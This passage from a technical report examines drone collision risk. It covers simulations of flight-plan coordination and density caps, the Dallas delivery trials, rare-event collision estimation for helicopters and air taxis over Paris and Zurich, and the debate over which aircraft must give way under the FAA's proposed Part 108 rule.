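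|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1% |
| 95% | 90% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 20% |
| 75% | 56% | 44% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |

The Denver result fits this calculation well. With 75 per cent participation, about 42 per cent of the collisions remained. Only about 26 per cent remained in the simple pattern, and Evans and colleagues suggest that the effect of participation may depend on how complex the traffic is. In both patterns, there were at least 25 times as many collisions when a quarter of flights stayed outside the system as when all flights took part.

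How well drones stayed inside their blocks mattered much less. Raising the conformance rate from 95 to 99 per cent made little difference in the simple pattern, and the team did not test 99 per cent in Denver. A drone that drifts a few metres out of its block is in danger only if another drone is just outside that block, which is rare in thin traffic.

But the model did not include wind, or drones that lose their radio link or fly off in the wrong direction. ASTM's own safety analysis estimates that coordination prevents between 99 and 99.9 per cent of collisions, and it lists two key variables, participation and the rate of abnormal events such as a drone leaving its plan. Evans and colleagues tested participation thoroughly but abnormal events only in their mildest form.

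### How the benefit changes with density

Coordination prevented about 99 per cent of collisions at every traffic level, so as traffic grew, the remaining collisions increased by the same proportion as they would have without coordination. If collisions grow with the square of the traffic, as in the gas model, a city with coordination could have about ten times as many flights before it had as many collisions as it would have had without coordination.

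The simulated traffic was sparse. Judging by the length of the trips, 600 flights an hour over Denver would put about 60 drones in the air at once, or a little over two per square kilometre, whereas the Vienna simulations reached about 27. In denser traffic, a drone that left its block would be more likely to meet another one, and new flights would have to be delayed longer to fit in. Evans and colleagues do not report how long the delays were.

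### Turning a risk limit into a cap on flights

Regulators could work backwards from a target level of safety to the number of drones it allows. DACUS, a European research project, did this in 2021 using deaths on the ground. Janisch, Sánchez-Escalonilla and colleagues, in *UAV Collision Risk as Part of U-space Demand and Capacity Balancing*, set the limit at one death per million flight hours and calculated the risk as:

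deaths per flight hour = (collisions per flight hour × deaths per collision) + deaths per flight hour from single drones that fail

The collision rate depends on drone density. Deaths per collision depend on how many people live below and how well buildings, trees and vehicles shelter them. The cap on drone density is the density at which the collision rate multiplied by deaths per collision reaches the allowed death rate.

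One study estimated the collision rate by placing drones at random, projecting their paths forward and counting the collisions. It then added a ground service that detects conflicts in flight and tells drones to move. The study counted a collision as avoided if there was time for the drone's next position report, one second for detection and four seconds for the manoeuvre. At 20 drones per square kilometre, the service cut collisions from 0.034 per flight hour to 0.0029 when drones reported every second, and to 0.0076 when they reported every five seconds.

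The table shows results for drones that report every second, use satellite positioning with correction signals, and trigger a conflict when they come within 10 metres of each other. In this setting, risk rose almost exactly in proportion to density. The cap in the last column is calculated from that proportion.

| Area | Inhabitants per km² | Deaths per million flight hours at 7 drones per km² | At 21 drones per km² | Cap (drones per km²) |
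|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid city centre | 12,000 | 2.56 | 7.88 | About 3 |
| Toulouse city centre | 5,500 | 1.14 | 3.52 | About 6 |
| Toledo outskirts | 900 | 0.34 | 1.04 | About 20 |
| Toledo city centre | 600 | 0.16 | 0.48 | About 44 |

Janisch and colleagues write that central Toulouse could accept seven drones per square kilometre, but in their results it slightly exceeds the limit at that density. The area that meets the limit is an industrial district on the outskirts, where buildings give people more shelter.

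The caps for quieter areas are probably too high, because the model assumes that every manoeuvre works and creates no new conflicts. With the 10-metre setting, each drone would get about 1.5 false alerts per flight hour, or more than 40 for every real collision course. Each false alert could send a drone towards another one.

In *Fe3*, a NASA simulation study by Xue, Rios and colleagues, avoidance software kept two drones apart in all 1,714 test encounters. When many drones crossed the same area, losses of separation began at about 30 drones per square nautical mile (nine per square kilometre), or about 20 (six per square kilometre) when radio messages could also be lost. Xue and colleagues attribute these losses to new conflicts that the avoidance manoeuvres created. They designed the traffic to produce conflicts, so losses might begin at higher densities in ordinary traffic.

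The European model does not include pre-flight coordination. Including it would raise the caps by an amount that depends on the kind of limit. The risk per flight hour grows in proportion to density, so under a limit per flight hour, preventing 99 per cent of collisions would allow about 100 times the density, unless failures of single drones reached the limit first. Evans and colleagues suggest limiting the number of collisions per year instead, which would allow only about ten times as many flights for the same 99 per cent. Both estimates are far above the densities at which anyone has simulated this kind of coordination.

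A cap also raises the question of who gets to fly. Under ASTM's default rule for flights of equal priority, the company that files first gets the airspace. The standard does not require fair access, but it does require keeping records that could help in writing such a requirement later.

### Deliveries around Dallas

In July 2024 the FAA allowed two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas beyond their operators' sight (FAA, 2024). The agency had already worked with NASA and industry to test the exchange of flight plans, as its *UFT Final Report* describes. According to the FAA's *Listening Session Industry* slides, the Dallas evaluation covers only uncontrolled airspace up to 400 feet and only the risk of drones hitting other drones.

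Virginia Tech's *First management system for drone traffic soars* (2025) describes the industry-led rollout of a drone traffic management system in North Texas in March 2025. In May, Wing and the food delivery company Flytrex announced that they had begun using the system in daily service (Business Wire, *Flytrex, Wing Implement Commercial Strategic Flight Coordination in Overlapping Airspace*). By January 2026 the national programme had 17 operators and service suppliers.

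The most detailed figures come from a Flytrex press release published by sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026). In January and February 2026, Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace around two suburbs, Little Elm and Wylie. In Wylie, a Wing base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. Both companies flew on 30 of 31 active days, and daily traffic in February was about three times that in January. Flytrex reports that the system removed every overlap between plans and that no airspace conflicts occurred. *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) attributes these results to the company and adds no independent check.

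The results show that competing companies can run the system every day, but they provide little evidence about collision risk because traffic was light. It averaged about 26 flights an hour across the two areas, compared with at least 100 in the simulations. If each flight lasted ten minutes, about four drones were in the air at once, or two in each area. If each area was the size of the box in the gas model example, the model predicts about 0.02 collisions in two months without any coordination. Even if crowding around the bases made the risk ten times higher, the most likely number of collisions would still be zero.

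The release also does not say how often plans overlapped before the software changed them, how often drones left their blocks, or whether the service ever failed. Those details would test the simulations better than a count of collisions. As of late 2026, there appear to be no published reports of a collision between rival companies' drones around Dallas or of an outage of the shared service.

Sharing plans with other operators would not have prevented the accidents Amazon's drones have had. On 4 February 2026, one hit an apartment building in Richardson, a Dallas suburb, and broke apart, according to AIAA's *Prime Air Drone Falls in Residential Area During Texas Test Operations* (2026). Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that two Amazon drones also collided during engine-failure tests at Pendleton, Oregon. Amazon has since expanded around Richardson,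 where noise may limit drone traffic before collision risk does. Schlosser (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone noise sparks resident revolt in Texas*, describes residents' complaints about noise.

### Aircraft outside the system

ASTM's standard covers only drones whose operators take part. Hobby drone operators usually do not, and neither do most pilots of helicopters and light aircraft. Whether commercial operators will be legally required to take part depends on a proposed US rule.

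In one partial exception for manned aircraft, an authorized organization can publish a block of airspace around a planned helicopter flight, and suppliers then pass it on to drone operators. This could work for a survey planned days ahead, but it is less useful for a medical or police helicopter that takes off at short notice.

Drones must therefore detect most manned aircraft in flight. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that most of the FAA's permissions to fly beyond the operator's sight rely on receiving ADS-B signals. Gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters do not have to broadcast these signals, and some police and military aircraft may switch them off. Other sensors can find these aircraft but have weaknesses. For example, microphones pick up traffic noise, and cameras struggle to distinguish aircraft from birds.

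Helicopter pilots cannot rely on detecting delivery drones. The FAA generally bars small drones from broadcasting their positions over ADS-B, partly because so many of them could overload the frequency.

Coordination among drones also changes which collisions are most common. In the gas model example, collisions between drones outnumber those with the light aircraft when there are more than about 50 drones. If coordination prevented 99 per cent of collisions between drones, that threshold would rise to about 5,000. Below that number, most remaining collisions would involve the light aircraft, which coordination among drones does not prevent.

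## Estimating very rare collisions with helicopters and air taxis

Regulators want collisions between drones and aircraft that carry people to be extremely rare, and events that rare are hard to measure even in simulation. Two European studies tried to estimate how often these collisions would happen before the traffic existed. In *D(emo)-CRAT Demonstration and Final Report*, Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues (2021) at the Dutch laboratory NLR simulated drones and air taxis flying south of Paris. In *Assessing Safety for U-space Airspace*, Schweiger, Moreno Solana and colleagues (2024) simulated drones and emergency medical helicopters over Zurich for the Swiss aviation office.

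### Why counting collisions fails

If the true rate is one collision in 100 million flight hours, a plain Monte Carlo simulation of 100 million hours has a 37 per cent chance of containing no collisions. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so an analyst who wants the rate to within about 10 per cent needs 100 collisions, which would take 10 billion simulated hours at that rate. Similarly, Katz and colleagues point out that encounter tests require billions of simulated encounters if the probability of a near mid-air collision is one in a billion.

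In the Paris study, a ten-core computer took about a thousandth of a second to simulate each flight without detect and avoid, and 60 to 250 times as long with it. At the speeds reported for air taxis with detect and avoid, simulating 10 billion flight hours would take roughly 70 to 260 years.

Importance sampling works well in tests with two aircraft because analysts know which starting positions are dangerous. They have much more difficulty predicting which combinations of conditions end in a collision when many flights share an area, pilots react late, and equipment fails at random times.

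### Breaking a rare collision into likelier steps

Two aircraft cannot collide without first coming within 100 metres of each other, then within 50 metres, then within 25. The interacting particle system method estimates the chance of each step separately. A "particle" is one run of the whole simulation, with all its aircraft, pilots and equipment. The method works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses a series of shrinking distances. In one Paris simulation they were 100 metres horizontally and 30 vertically, then 50 and 15, then 25 and 10, and finally 11.3 and 2.5, the size of an air taxi.
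2. The computer starts a set number of runs and follows each one until any two aircraft come within the first distance or the simulated period ends.
3. It saves the complete state of every run that reached the distance, including positions, speeds, failed equipment and what the pilots know. The share of runs that got this far is the first probability.
4. It copies the saved runs at random until it has the original number again. Each copy then continues towards the next distance with new random events.
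5. It repeats this for each distance, counts the collisions in the last stage, and multiplies the results of all the stages.

Suppose that each run covers one flight hour, each stage has 10,000 runs, and 1 run in 100 reaches the next distance every time. In the first stage, 100 runs reach 100 metres. The computer makes about 100 copies of each, and 100 of these 10,000 copies reach 50 metres. The same happens at 25 metres, and in the last stage 100 runs end in a collision. The probability is:

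0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001

Together, the four stages give an estimate of one collision in 100 million flight hours, using at most 40,000 simulated hours. Each stage has a random error of about 10 per cent, which gives the combined estimate an error of about 20 per cent. Plain simulation would need 2.5 billion hours to be as accurate.

The shares can be multiplied without assuming that the steps are independent, because the computer measures each share only among runs that have already passed the earlier distances, and each copy keeps the errors and failures that brought its aircraft together. Mishra, Maskell and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation*, applied a closely related method to conflicts and found that it could cut the number of samples by a factor of ten or more.

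The method can still give misleading results. If only three runs reach the first distance, all later runs descend from those three, and the final estimate may look much more certain than it is. Copying a run also helps only if chance can still change the outcome. If the sensor errors and the pilot's delay are already fixed, every copy ends the same way. Stroeve and colleagues recommend adding constantly changing sensor noise and more varied pilot responses, partly to make the method more effective. They also suggest selecting runs by relative speed as well as distance. Two aircraft flying side by side 90 metres apart are in much less danger than two approaching head-on at the same distance.

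### Drones and air taxis south of Paris

The simulated area measures 24 by 16 kilometres. Air taxis fly between three suburbs, small drones carry out surveillance over the suburbs, and fixed-wing drones cross the area or fly between two aerodromes. The air taxis carry passengers but no pilot, and every aircraft has its own remote pilot on the ground.

The model has 224 adjustable parameters. Some describe normal variation, such as wind, errors in measured position and height, radio delays and pilots' reaction times. Others describe failures, such as an engine stopping, satellite positioning or the radio link failing, an operator planning a flight at the wrong height, or a pilot ignoring an alert.

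The simulated aircraft detect each other through ADS-B. Each one runs DAIDALUS, NASA's reference detect-and-avoid software, which projects paths forward in straight lines and suggests turns or changes of height. Only the remote pilot can act on these suggestions. A shorter paper on the same simulation, *Close proximity and collision risk assessment of drones and urban air mobility*, lists what the simulation omits: manned aircraft, deconfliction of flights before take-off, and automatic manoeuvres.

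The table gives the rate at which aircraft came within 50 metres horizontally and 15 metres vertically of another.

| Traffic | Close passes per 1,000 flight hours, without detect and avoid | With detect and avoid | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing drones crossing the area | 2.9 | 0.3 | 10 times |
| Fixed-wing drones between the aerodromes | 59 | 2.7 | 22 times |
| Air taxis between two suburbs | 22 | 4.8 | 4.5 times |
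| Surveillance drones | 71 | 9.7 | 7 times |
| Air taxis and crossing drones together | 19 | 3.0 | 6 times |

Detect-and-avoid helped air taxis least. All of their remaining close passes were over the suburbs, where they take off and land vertically. DAIDALUS was not designed for vertical flight, so the team switched it off during those phases, and an arriving air taxi could suddenly meet one that was climbing. Air taxis could also use landing sites very close together. Even basic planning of departures and arrivals would prevent many of these passes.

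*A Layered Structure Approach to Assure Urban Air Mobility Safety and Efficiency*, a 2023 European paper, proposes putting small drones in a lower layer and air taxis above them. Each landing site would have a reserved column of airspace that closes to other drones when an air taxi is due. According to the paper's calculations, a 10-metre buffer between the layers would be enough to meet its safety target. Such a thin buffer would not help against a drone whose operator planned its flight in the wrong layer, one of the failures in the Paris model.

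Many of the fixed-wing drones' remaining close passes happened at the edges of the simulated area, where aircraft appeared too suddenly for anyone to react. This is a flaw in the simulation, so detect and avoid probably works better for these drones than the table suggests.

To estimate collisions, the team deliberately made the risk high by putting all the air taxis at 1,200 feet. The probability per flight fell from 1 in 100 for coming within the widest distance to 1 in 10,000 for a collision. With flights of about 18 minutes, that is about one collision per aircraft every 3,000 flight hours.

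This study demonstrates the method on collisions that are not very rare. The simulation covered 360,000 flights. At a collision risk of 1 in 10,000 per flight, a plain simulation of the same size would have contained about 18 collisions between pairs of air taxis. The team could have checked the method against such a count but does not report one. On average, only about two air taxis were in the air at once, so the results also provide little evidence about dense traffic.

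### Failures that aircraft share

Safety calculations often multiply together the probabilities that each aircraft's equipment fails. Suppose each drone is without its radio link for one hour in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two drones on a collision course will both be without a link one time in a million. But if both links go through the same ground station, and the station is down for one hour in 10,000, both drones lose their links about 100 times as often. Engineers call this kind of shared failure a common-cause failure. It is especially harmful in the Paris model because a remote pilot without a link cannot respond to an alert.

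Satellite positioning creates another dependence. Drones in the model use it to navigate and to broadcast their positions, so a drone that loses the signal disappears from its neighbours' detect-and-avoid software. If the signal fails across the region, no aircraft can find the others. An error that shifts every drone's measured position by the same amount in the same direction is less harmful, because the distances between drones stay correct. It would still put the drones in the wrong place relative to a helicopter whose pilot is navigating by eye.

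Airliners may face the same problem. In *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry*, Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues (2025) studied halving airliners' vertical separation to 500 feet by using satellite navigation to measure height. The calculated risk met the target by a small margin, but they list jamming and false satellite signals among the remaining problems.

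A regional failure may be so rare that it never appears in the first stage of a simulation. Stroeve and colleagues therefore simulated each combination of working and failed systems separately, multiplied each result by the probability of that combination, and added the products. They considered two shared systems, the radio link and the accuracy of satellite positioning, for fixed-wing drones flying at one height between the aerodromes.

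The probability of a close pass was similar in all four combinations, though somewhat higher when the link was lost and positioning was inaccurate at the same time. Because failures are rare, almost all of the risk came from normal operation, in which drones arrived and departed without any plan to keep them apart.

This result would probably not hold in a better organised airspace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the collision risk per flight hour is 10⁻⁴ in normal operation and 10⁻³ during a regional outage, which affects one hour in 10,000. Outages then add 10⁻⁷ to the average risk, a thousandth of what normal operation contributes. If better planning cuts the normal risk to 10⁻⁸ but does not help during outages, outages contribute ten times as much as normal operation. As collisions become rarer, the estimate depends more on failures that nobody has good data on.

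The way the team simulated failures may also hide some of their effect. A regional failure began at a random moment in a 12-hour run and later ended. If the failure lasted half an hour and multiplied the risk by ten during that time, the average risk over the run would rise by only about 38 per cent.

Simulating every combination also becomes impractical as the number of shared systems grows, since ten systems already have 1,024 combinations. Blom, Bakker and Krystul (2007) developed a version of the method for air traffic in which many rare failures matter. It groups the failures and uses importance sampling to make switches between groups more frequent. Like any other method, it omits failures that the modellers did not think of.

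### How much the Paris results depend on the assumptions

When fixed-wing drones flying between the aerodromes used random heights from 2,000 to 3,000 feet instead of all flying at 2,500, close passes fell to a tenth without detect and avoid and to a twelfth with it. Giving each direction its own height cut them to a fifth without detect and avoid and to a tenth with it. Vertical spacing worked well with detect and avoid in both cases.

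In the simulation, doubling the traffic from four to eight aircraft an hour raised each flight's chance of a close pass by a factor of 1.3 without detect and avoid and 2.7 with it, whereas the gas model predicts a factor of 2. The larger increase with detect and avoid could mean that manoeuvres created new conflicts, but Stroeve and colleagues suspect the cause was the edge of the simulated area, where more drones appeared close together before the software could act. The simulation does not show which explanation is right.

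Each simulated remote pilot looks after one aircraft, understands every alert correctly, waits for a random delay and then manoeuvres, returning to the planned route when the alert ends. Unlike the pilots in the Colorado simulations, they don't try to predict what other pilots will do. The team compared pilots whose delay averaged nine seconds, a figure taken from tests with people, with pilots whose delay averaged three.

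For drones crossing the area, pilots prevented the most close passes when they reacted quickly and changed both height and direction. If they changed only one, changing height worked better. The Paris drones were few and all cruised at 2,500 feet, so a drone that climbed moved away from almost all the traffic. This explains the apparent conflict with the Delft finding that vertical manoeuvres alone lower the maximum density.

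For air taxis, delayed pilot responses made almost no difference. Stroeve and colleagues do not fully understand why, but suggest that the lower speed of air taxis may explain it. The close passes during take-off and landing may also be part of the explanation, since a pilot whose software is switched off gets no alert to respond to. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, because a regulator might otherwise conclude that slow responses are safe.

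The most optimistic assumption may be that each aircraft has its own pilot. Operators hope to have one person supervise many drones, and the team recommends modelling this. Two drones on a collision course could then depend on the same busy pilot, another common-cause failure. *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2023) later introduced a more detailed pilot model that also varies how strongly pilots manoeuvre.

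### Emergency helicopters over Zurich

The Zurich study covers 94 square kilometres of the city up to 150 metres above the ground. Its helicopters fly to and from the five busiest hospitals on 32 two-way routes, at about 250 km/h. The drones fly between random points at 54 km/h, avoid five no-fly zones and have their departures scheduled to keep them apart. The drones and helicopters do not react to one another.

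Schweiger and colleagues estimated the collision rate in four steps:

1. They raised the traffic to as many as 200 drone flights an hour and three helicopter flights an hour on each route. In 311 runs, drones and helicopters came within 100 metres of each other 27,028 times and within 10 metres 500 times. The team counted the closer passes as collisions, so about 1.9 per cent of losses of separation ended in a collision.
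2. They simulated the expected traffic, with 48 drone flights an hour and 0.011 helicopter flights an hour on each route. Drones and helicopters lost separation 98 times in 87.8 helicopter flight hours, or 1.12 times an hour.
3. They multiplied the two results to get 0.021 collisions per helicopter flight hour, or one every 47 hours.
4. They checked this against a formula based on the gas model, which gave 0.032.

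The first three steps are a simpler form of the Paris method with a single intermediate distance. The computer measures the second probability in heavier traffic, where collisions are common, instead of copying runs. This is reasonable as long as the aircraft don't react to each other, because the chance that a 100-metre pass becomes a 10-metre pass should not depend on how many other drones are flying. If the aircraft did avoid each other, that chance could change with traffic density, and the shortcut would no longer be reliable.

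In the simulated traffic, one collision every 47 helicopter flight hours would mean about five a year. The study compares this rate with a target of 10⁻⁷ collisions per flight hour, taken from the international guidelines for assessing the risk of drone flights. The estimated rate is about 210,000 times the target. Drones flew far more hours than helicopters, so the same collisions amount to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per drone flight hour, or 1,800 times the target. The target applies to aircraft that are trying to avoid each other, which the simulated aircraft were not doing.

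The study gives no results with protective measures, but Schweiger and colleagues list several that future simulations could test, including warnings to drone operators, detect and avoid, and fixed or temporary no-fly zones around helicopter routes. If three independent measures each worked as well as TCAS does when both crews follow it, they would bring the collision rate per helicopter hour just below the target. But if all three relied on the same satellite signal, and it failed for one hour in 10,000, collisions during the outages alone would put the rate at about 20 times the target.

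The random error in the Zurich estimate is only about 11 per cent, but the definitions leave a larger doubt. The study defines a collision only by horizontal distance. For aircraft flying straight past each other, a pass within 10 metres should be a tenth as likely as one within 100 metres, but the simulation found only about one for every 53. The software may have applied a height limit that the definitions omit, or it may have checked positions too rarely. A helicopter and a drone approach each other at about 70 metres per second, so a check once a second would miss more than three quarters of the 10-metre passes. In that case the true rate would be about five times higher.

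The simulated helicopters' height, by contrast, could make the estimate too high. Flight records for the area showed that aircraft flying under visual rules were mostly 1,000 to 4,500 feet above the ground. The simulated helicopters cruised at about 430 feet on average, among the drones. If real helicopters descend to that height only near hospitals, they will meet fewer drones than the simulated ones did.

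The gas-model check does not settle these questions. It assumes up to 48 drones in the air at once, whereas the simulated flight hours imply an average of about six or seven. The two rates are close, but they seem to describe different traffic.

### What European law requires

U-space is the European name for digital traffic services for drones and for the airspace in which drones must use them. Since January 2023, European Union rules have required a country to assess the risks before it designates an area as U-space. NLR's *U-space Airspace Risk Assessment* says the assessment must identify hazards in the air and on the ground and ways to reduce them. Eurocontrol's guidelines add security, privacy and environmental risks.

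The assessment also helps a country decide which services to require and how many drones to allow. One mandatory service gives drone operators information about nearby aircraft that make their positions known. Another measure, dynamic airspace reconfiguration, temporarily closes part of a U-space area to drones so that a manned aircraft can pass. It applies only to manned aircraft that receive an air traffic control service. Controllers could use it for rescue helicopters in the Zurich area, which lies inside the airport's control zone, but it would not protect helicopters in uncontrolled airspace.

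Simulations like these can show a regulator where drones and helicopters are most likely to meet, and whether halving the number of drones would reduce the risk more than closing a few routes. As in the Denver simulations, such comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates, and Stroeve and colleagues consider them the most important use of their model for now. To show that an area meets a target of 10⁻⁷, a regulator needs the absolute rate, and neither study provides one for traffic with all its protections in place.

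There is also little data to check the models against. Schweiger and colleagues had no recorded drone traffic for the city and no standard model of how drones fly. There is also no agreed separation minimum between drones and manned aircraft. According to CORDIS, a newer European project called U-AGREE is developing risk models for cities, for power lines and similar routes, and for air taxi landing sites.

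Research on airspace reconfiguration has focused on whether people can operate it. In *Dynamic Airspace Re-configuration for Tactical Drone Mission Changes*, Teutsch, Petersen and colleagues (2025) tested it with controllers in a simulator, using drone missions near the approaches to Amsterdam Schiphol airport. They concluded that the procedures needed only minor changes before flight tests. Schweiger and colleagues planned to study how reconfiguration affects collision risk as part of a project called ENSURE. In *UAS In-flight Mission Changes*, Teutsch, Bos and colleagues (2026) describe that project's aim as a common interface between air traffic control and U-space.

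A collision estimate for reconfiguration would also have to include the drones that move out of the way. If controllers closed half of an area and all its drones moved into the other half, the gas model predicts that the rate of collisions between drones would double until the airspace reopened. The drones would also all be manoeuvring at the same time.

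## The proposed United States rule on which aircraft must give way

In the Zurich simulations, drones and helicopters never gave way to each other. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which includes rules on which of them should. It would replace case-by-case permission for flying drones beyond the operator's sight with standing rules, and a companion rule, Part 146, would regulate the companies that help keep those drones apart. A small drone must currently give way to every other aircraft, but under Part 108 a light aircraft or helicopter that doesn't broadcast its position would often have to give way to the drone.

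Congress ordered the FAA to issue a final rule within 16 months of the proposal, by 7 December 2026, but the agency missed the deadline. On 8 December the text was still with the White House office that reviews federal regulations, where it had been since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final rule may differ from the proposal described here. Meanwhile, the FAA continues to grant individual waivers, and GAO counted more than 1,000 of them by December 2025.

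### Who would have priority

Part 108 would cover deliveries, farming, surveying, public safety and some other flights, up to 400 feet above the ground. The heaviest drones could weigh 1,320 pounds, as much as a small two-seat aeroplane. In *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the public comments in January, the FAA describes the drones as having "presumptive right-of-way" over manned aircraft, with four exceptions. A drone would have to give way to a manned aircraft that:

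- is broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative device
- is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports
- is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- is over a Category 5 area, the densest of five population categories, which consists mainly of big-city centres

Under the proposed rule, the aircraft a drone must detect are not quite the same as those it must give way to. Every drone would need equipment that automatically detects and avoids aircraft that broadcast their position. Only drones in Class B or C airspace or over Category 5 areas would also have to detect aircraft that don't.

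| Manned aircraft | Who gives way | Must the drone be able to detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting its position | Drone | Yes |
| Silent, in Class B or C airspace | Drone | Yes |
| Silent, over a Category 5 area | Drone | Yes |
| Silent, taking off or landing elsewhere | Drone | No |
| Silent, anywhere else | Manned aircraft | No |

In the fourth row, a drone would have to give way to an aircraft it might have no way to detect, such as a glider landing at a rural airfield. The proposal reduces this problem by barring drones from interfering with traffic at airports and heliports.

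According to a summary by NAAA, the association of crop-dusting pilots, unmanned aircraft would not have to yield to broadcasting aircraft or airport traffic in "shielded areas". These are places close to infrastructure where the FAA does not expect manned aircraft. A helicopter inspecting a power line could lose priority there even while broadcasting.

Drones would stay clear of each other mainly through the kind of flight-plan sharing that delivery companies already use around Dallas. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says operators would use automated data service providers approved by the agency under Part 146. An operator could also act as its own provider. This would put commercial flights under Part 108 into a common system.

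### The FAA's reasoning

The idea of basing priority on equipment came from an advisory committee that the FAA set up in 2021. The committee recommended that manned aircraft without a broadcasting device should yield to drones at low altitude. The FAA later told GAO that this overlooked aircraft that have no such device and police or defence flights that may switch theirs off, and that these aircraft might not be able to give way. The FAA's own proposal adds exceptions for manned aircraft but keeps the committee's basic approach.

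The agency considered requiring every manned aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast by ADS-B but decided against it because of the cost and burden. Instead, owners could choose to buy a device and keep their priority. In most airspace, drone operators would avoid the cost of sensors to detect aircraft that are not broadcasting.

The FAA justified the stricter duty in Class B and C airspace by pointing to the number of manned aircraft flying low near the airports there. But GAO notes that aircraft in these classes must already broadcast, apart from limited exceptions, so few of them are silent. The risk from undetected aircraft depends on both the number of aircraft in the area and the share that are silent. To use invented numbers, a drone near a large airport might meet 1,000 manned aircraft in a given period, 1 per cent of them silent, while a drone in open country might meet 100, 30 per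 cent of them silent. The drone near the airport would then meet 10 silent aircraft and the one in open country would meet 30.

Neither the fact sheet nor the January notice gives figures that could settle which of these places is more dangerous, such as an expected collision rate, a target level of safety or a risk ratio for the new arrangement. The passages of reasoning that pilots' groups quote from the proposal compare the risks only in words.

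More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments that the FAA describes in its January notice discussed which aircraft should have priority. The agency then reopened the comment period for 14 days, but all seven of its questions were about devices for manned aircraft, not sensors that drones might carry. It asked, for example, which devices are on sale, which standard should apply, and whether a device should warn the pilot when it fails.

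### The pilots' case

Pilots' groups object first to the principle of giving drones priority. Existing rules generally favour the less manoeuvrable aircraft, so a balloon has priority over an aeroplane. Drones can stop, hover and change direction more abruptly than almost anything else in the air, so AOPA (2025) argues that they should yield. AOPA would allow a few exceptions, such as for a drone hovering beside a structure it is inspecting.

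Their second objection is that pilots can't avoid drones they can't see. AOPA cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which modelled pilots flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. The chance of spotting a small drone was far below 50 per cent in every case, and well below 10 per cent for hobby-sized drones. Part 108 would require anti-collision lights, which might improve these odds, and its larger drones would be easier to see. Even so, a rule that makes the pilot responsible for avoidance relies on the pilot's eyesight, the weaker of the two ways to detect the other aircraft.

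Some pilots could not give way even if they saw the drone. General Aviation News (2025) reports objections from the Experimental Aircraft Association, whose members include balloonists who cannot maneuver out of a drone's path. The US hang gliding association told the FAA in 2022 that drones are hard to see and fly faster than its members do. At least 17,000 American aircraft have no electrical system, according to AOPA, so they cannot carry standard ADS-B equipment.

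The rules would also be hard to follow from a cockpit. Population categories have no visible boundaries on the ground, so a pilot might cross from one into another and lose priority without noticing. AOPA also asks when a departure ends, and whether a helicopter landing in a field counts as landing at a heliport.

AOPA wants the FAA to approve the devices faster and subsidize their purchase. It also wants every drone under Part 108 to be able to detect, in all airspace, aircraft that do not broadcast their position. It argues that drone operators should pay for this capability because they are the newcomers. By contrast, NBAA (2026), which represents companies that fly their own aircraft, wants every aircraft to share its position.

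### Drone operators disagree with each other

Ambrose, in *Rulemaking Watch*, describes the comments the FAA received after it reopened the question. Many drone operators supported the change of priority because it would reduce the need for expensive onboard sensors. The Small UAV Coalition wanted manned aircraft below 500 feet to keep priority only if they broadcast. The Commercial Drone Alliance accepted that drones should keep yielding to broadcasting aircraft, but wanted every manned aircraft below 500 feet to carry a broadcasting device.

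The delivery companies Wing and Amazon disagreed about sensors. Wing opposed a general requirement to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position, arguing that it would add weight and complexity without a matching gain in safety. A heavier drone also does more damage when it hits an aircraft. Amazon wanted every drone under Part 108 to have detect and avoid. Citing its delivery flights, it argued that broadcasting devices fail and that drones also meet birds, kites and other obstacles.

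Each company's position suits the drones it already flies. Amazon has developed onboard sensing, so the requirement would cost it less than it would cost competitors. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but the equipment has limits. In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other.

AUVSI, the drone industry's main trade association, proposed that operators could use ground sensors, restrict where drones fly, coordinate plans or have drones pause in flight, as well as fitting sensors on board.

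### What the devices can and cannot do

Makers of position-broadcasting equipment see a gap between full ADS-B installations and aircraft that carry nothing, which a portable, battery-powered device could fill. Such a device would provide electronic conspicuity, meaning that other aircraft could detect the aircraft carrying it electronically. Manufacturers generally suggested an existing standard, DO-282C, as a starting point, but acknowledged that it does not meet every requirement in the proposal.

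Wing pointed to the uAvionix SkyEcho, a portable unit meant to help nearby aircraft notice each other, not to support air traffic control. Requiring it to perform as well as installed ADS-B would make it more expensive, and a drone two miles away may not need the extra performance. Qualcomm, which makes communications chips, proposed a device that combines a mobile-phone connection with a short-range radio signal. The phone network could carry positions over long distances, and the radio would still work where coverage was poor.

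The FAA previously wrote performance standards for a simpler device, the Traffic Awareness Beacon System, but GAO found that no manufacturer had produced it, partly because of development costs. In the FAA's 2024 tests of portable ADS-B devices, signal strength depended on where the pilot mounted the device, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built, and losses from these factors could compound each other.

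Some drones have no receiver of their own, and their operators send them traffic data from ground stations over the control link. AOPA points out that the proposed devices would transmit only to nearby aircraft, so those ground stations would not pass their signals on. A pilot who bought a device would gain priority, but such a drone would not detect the aircraft. AOPA therefore wants a receiver on every drone.

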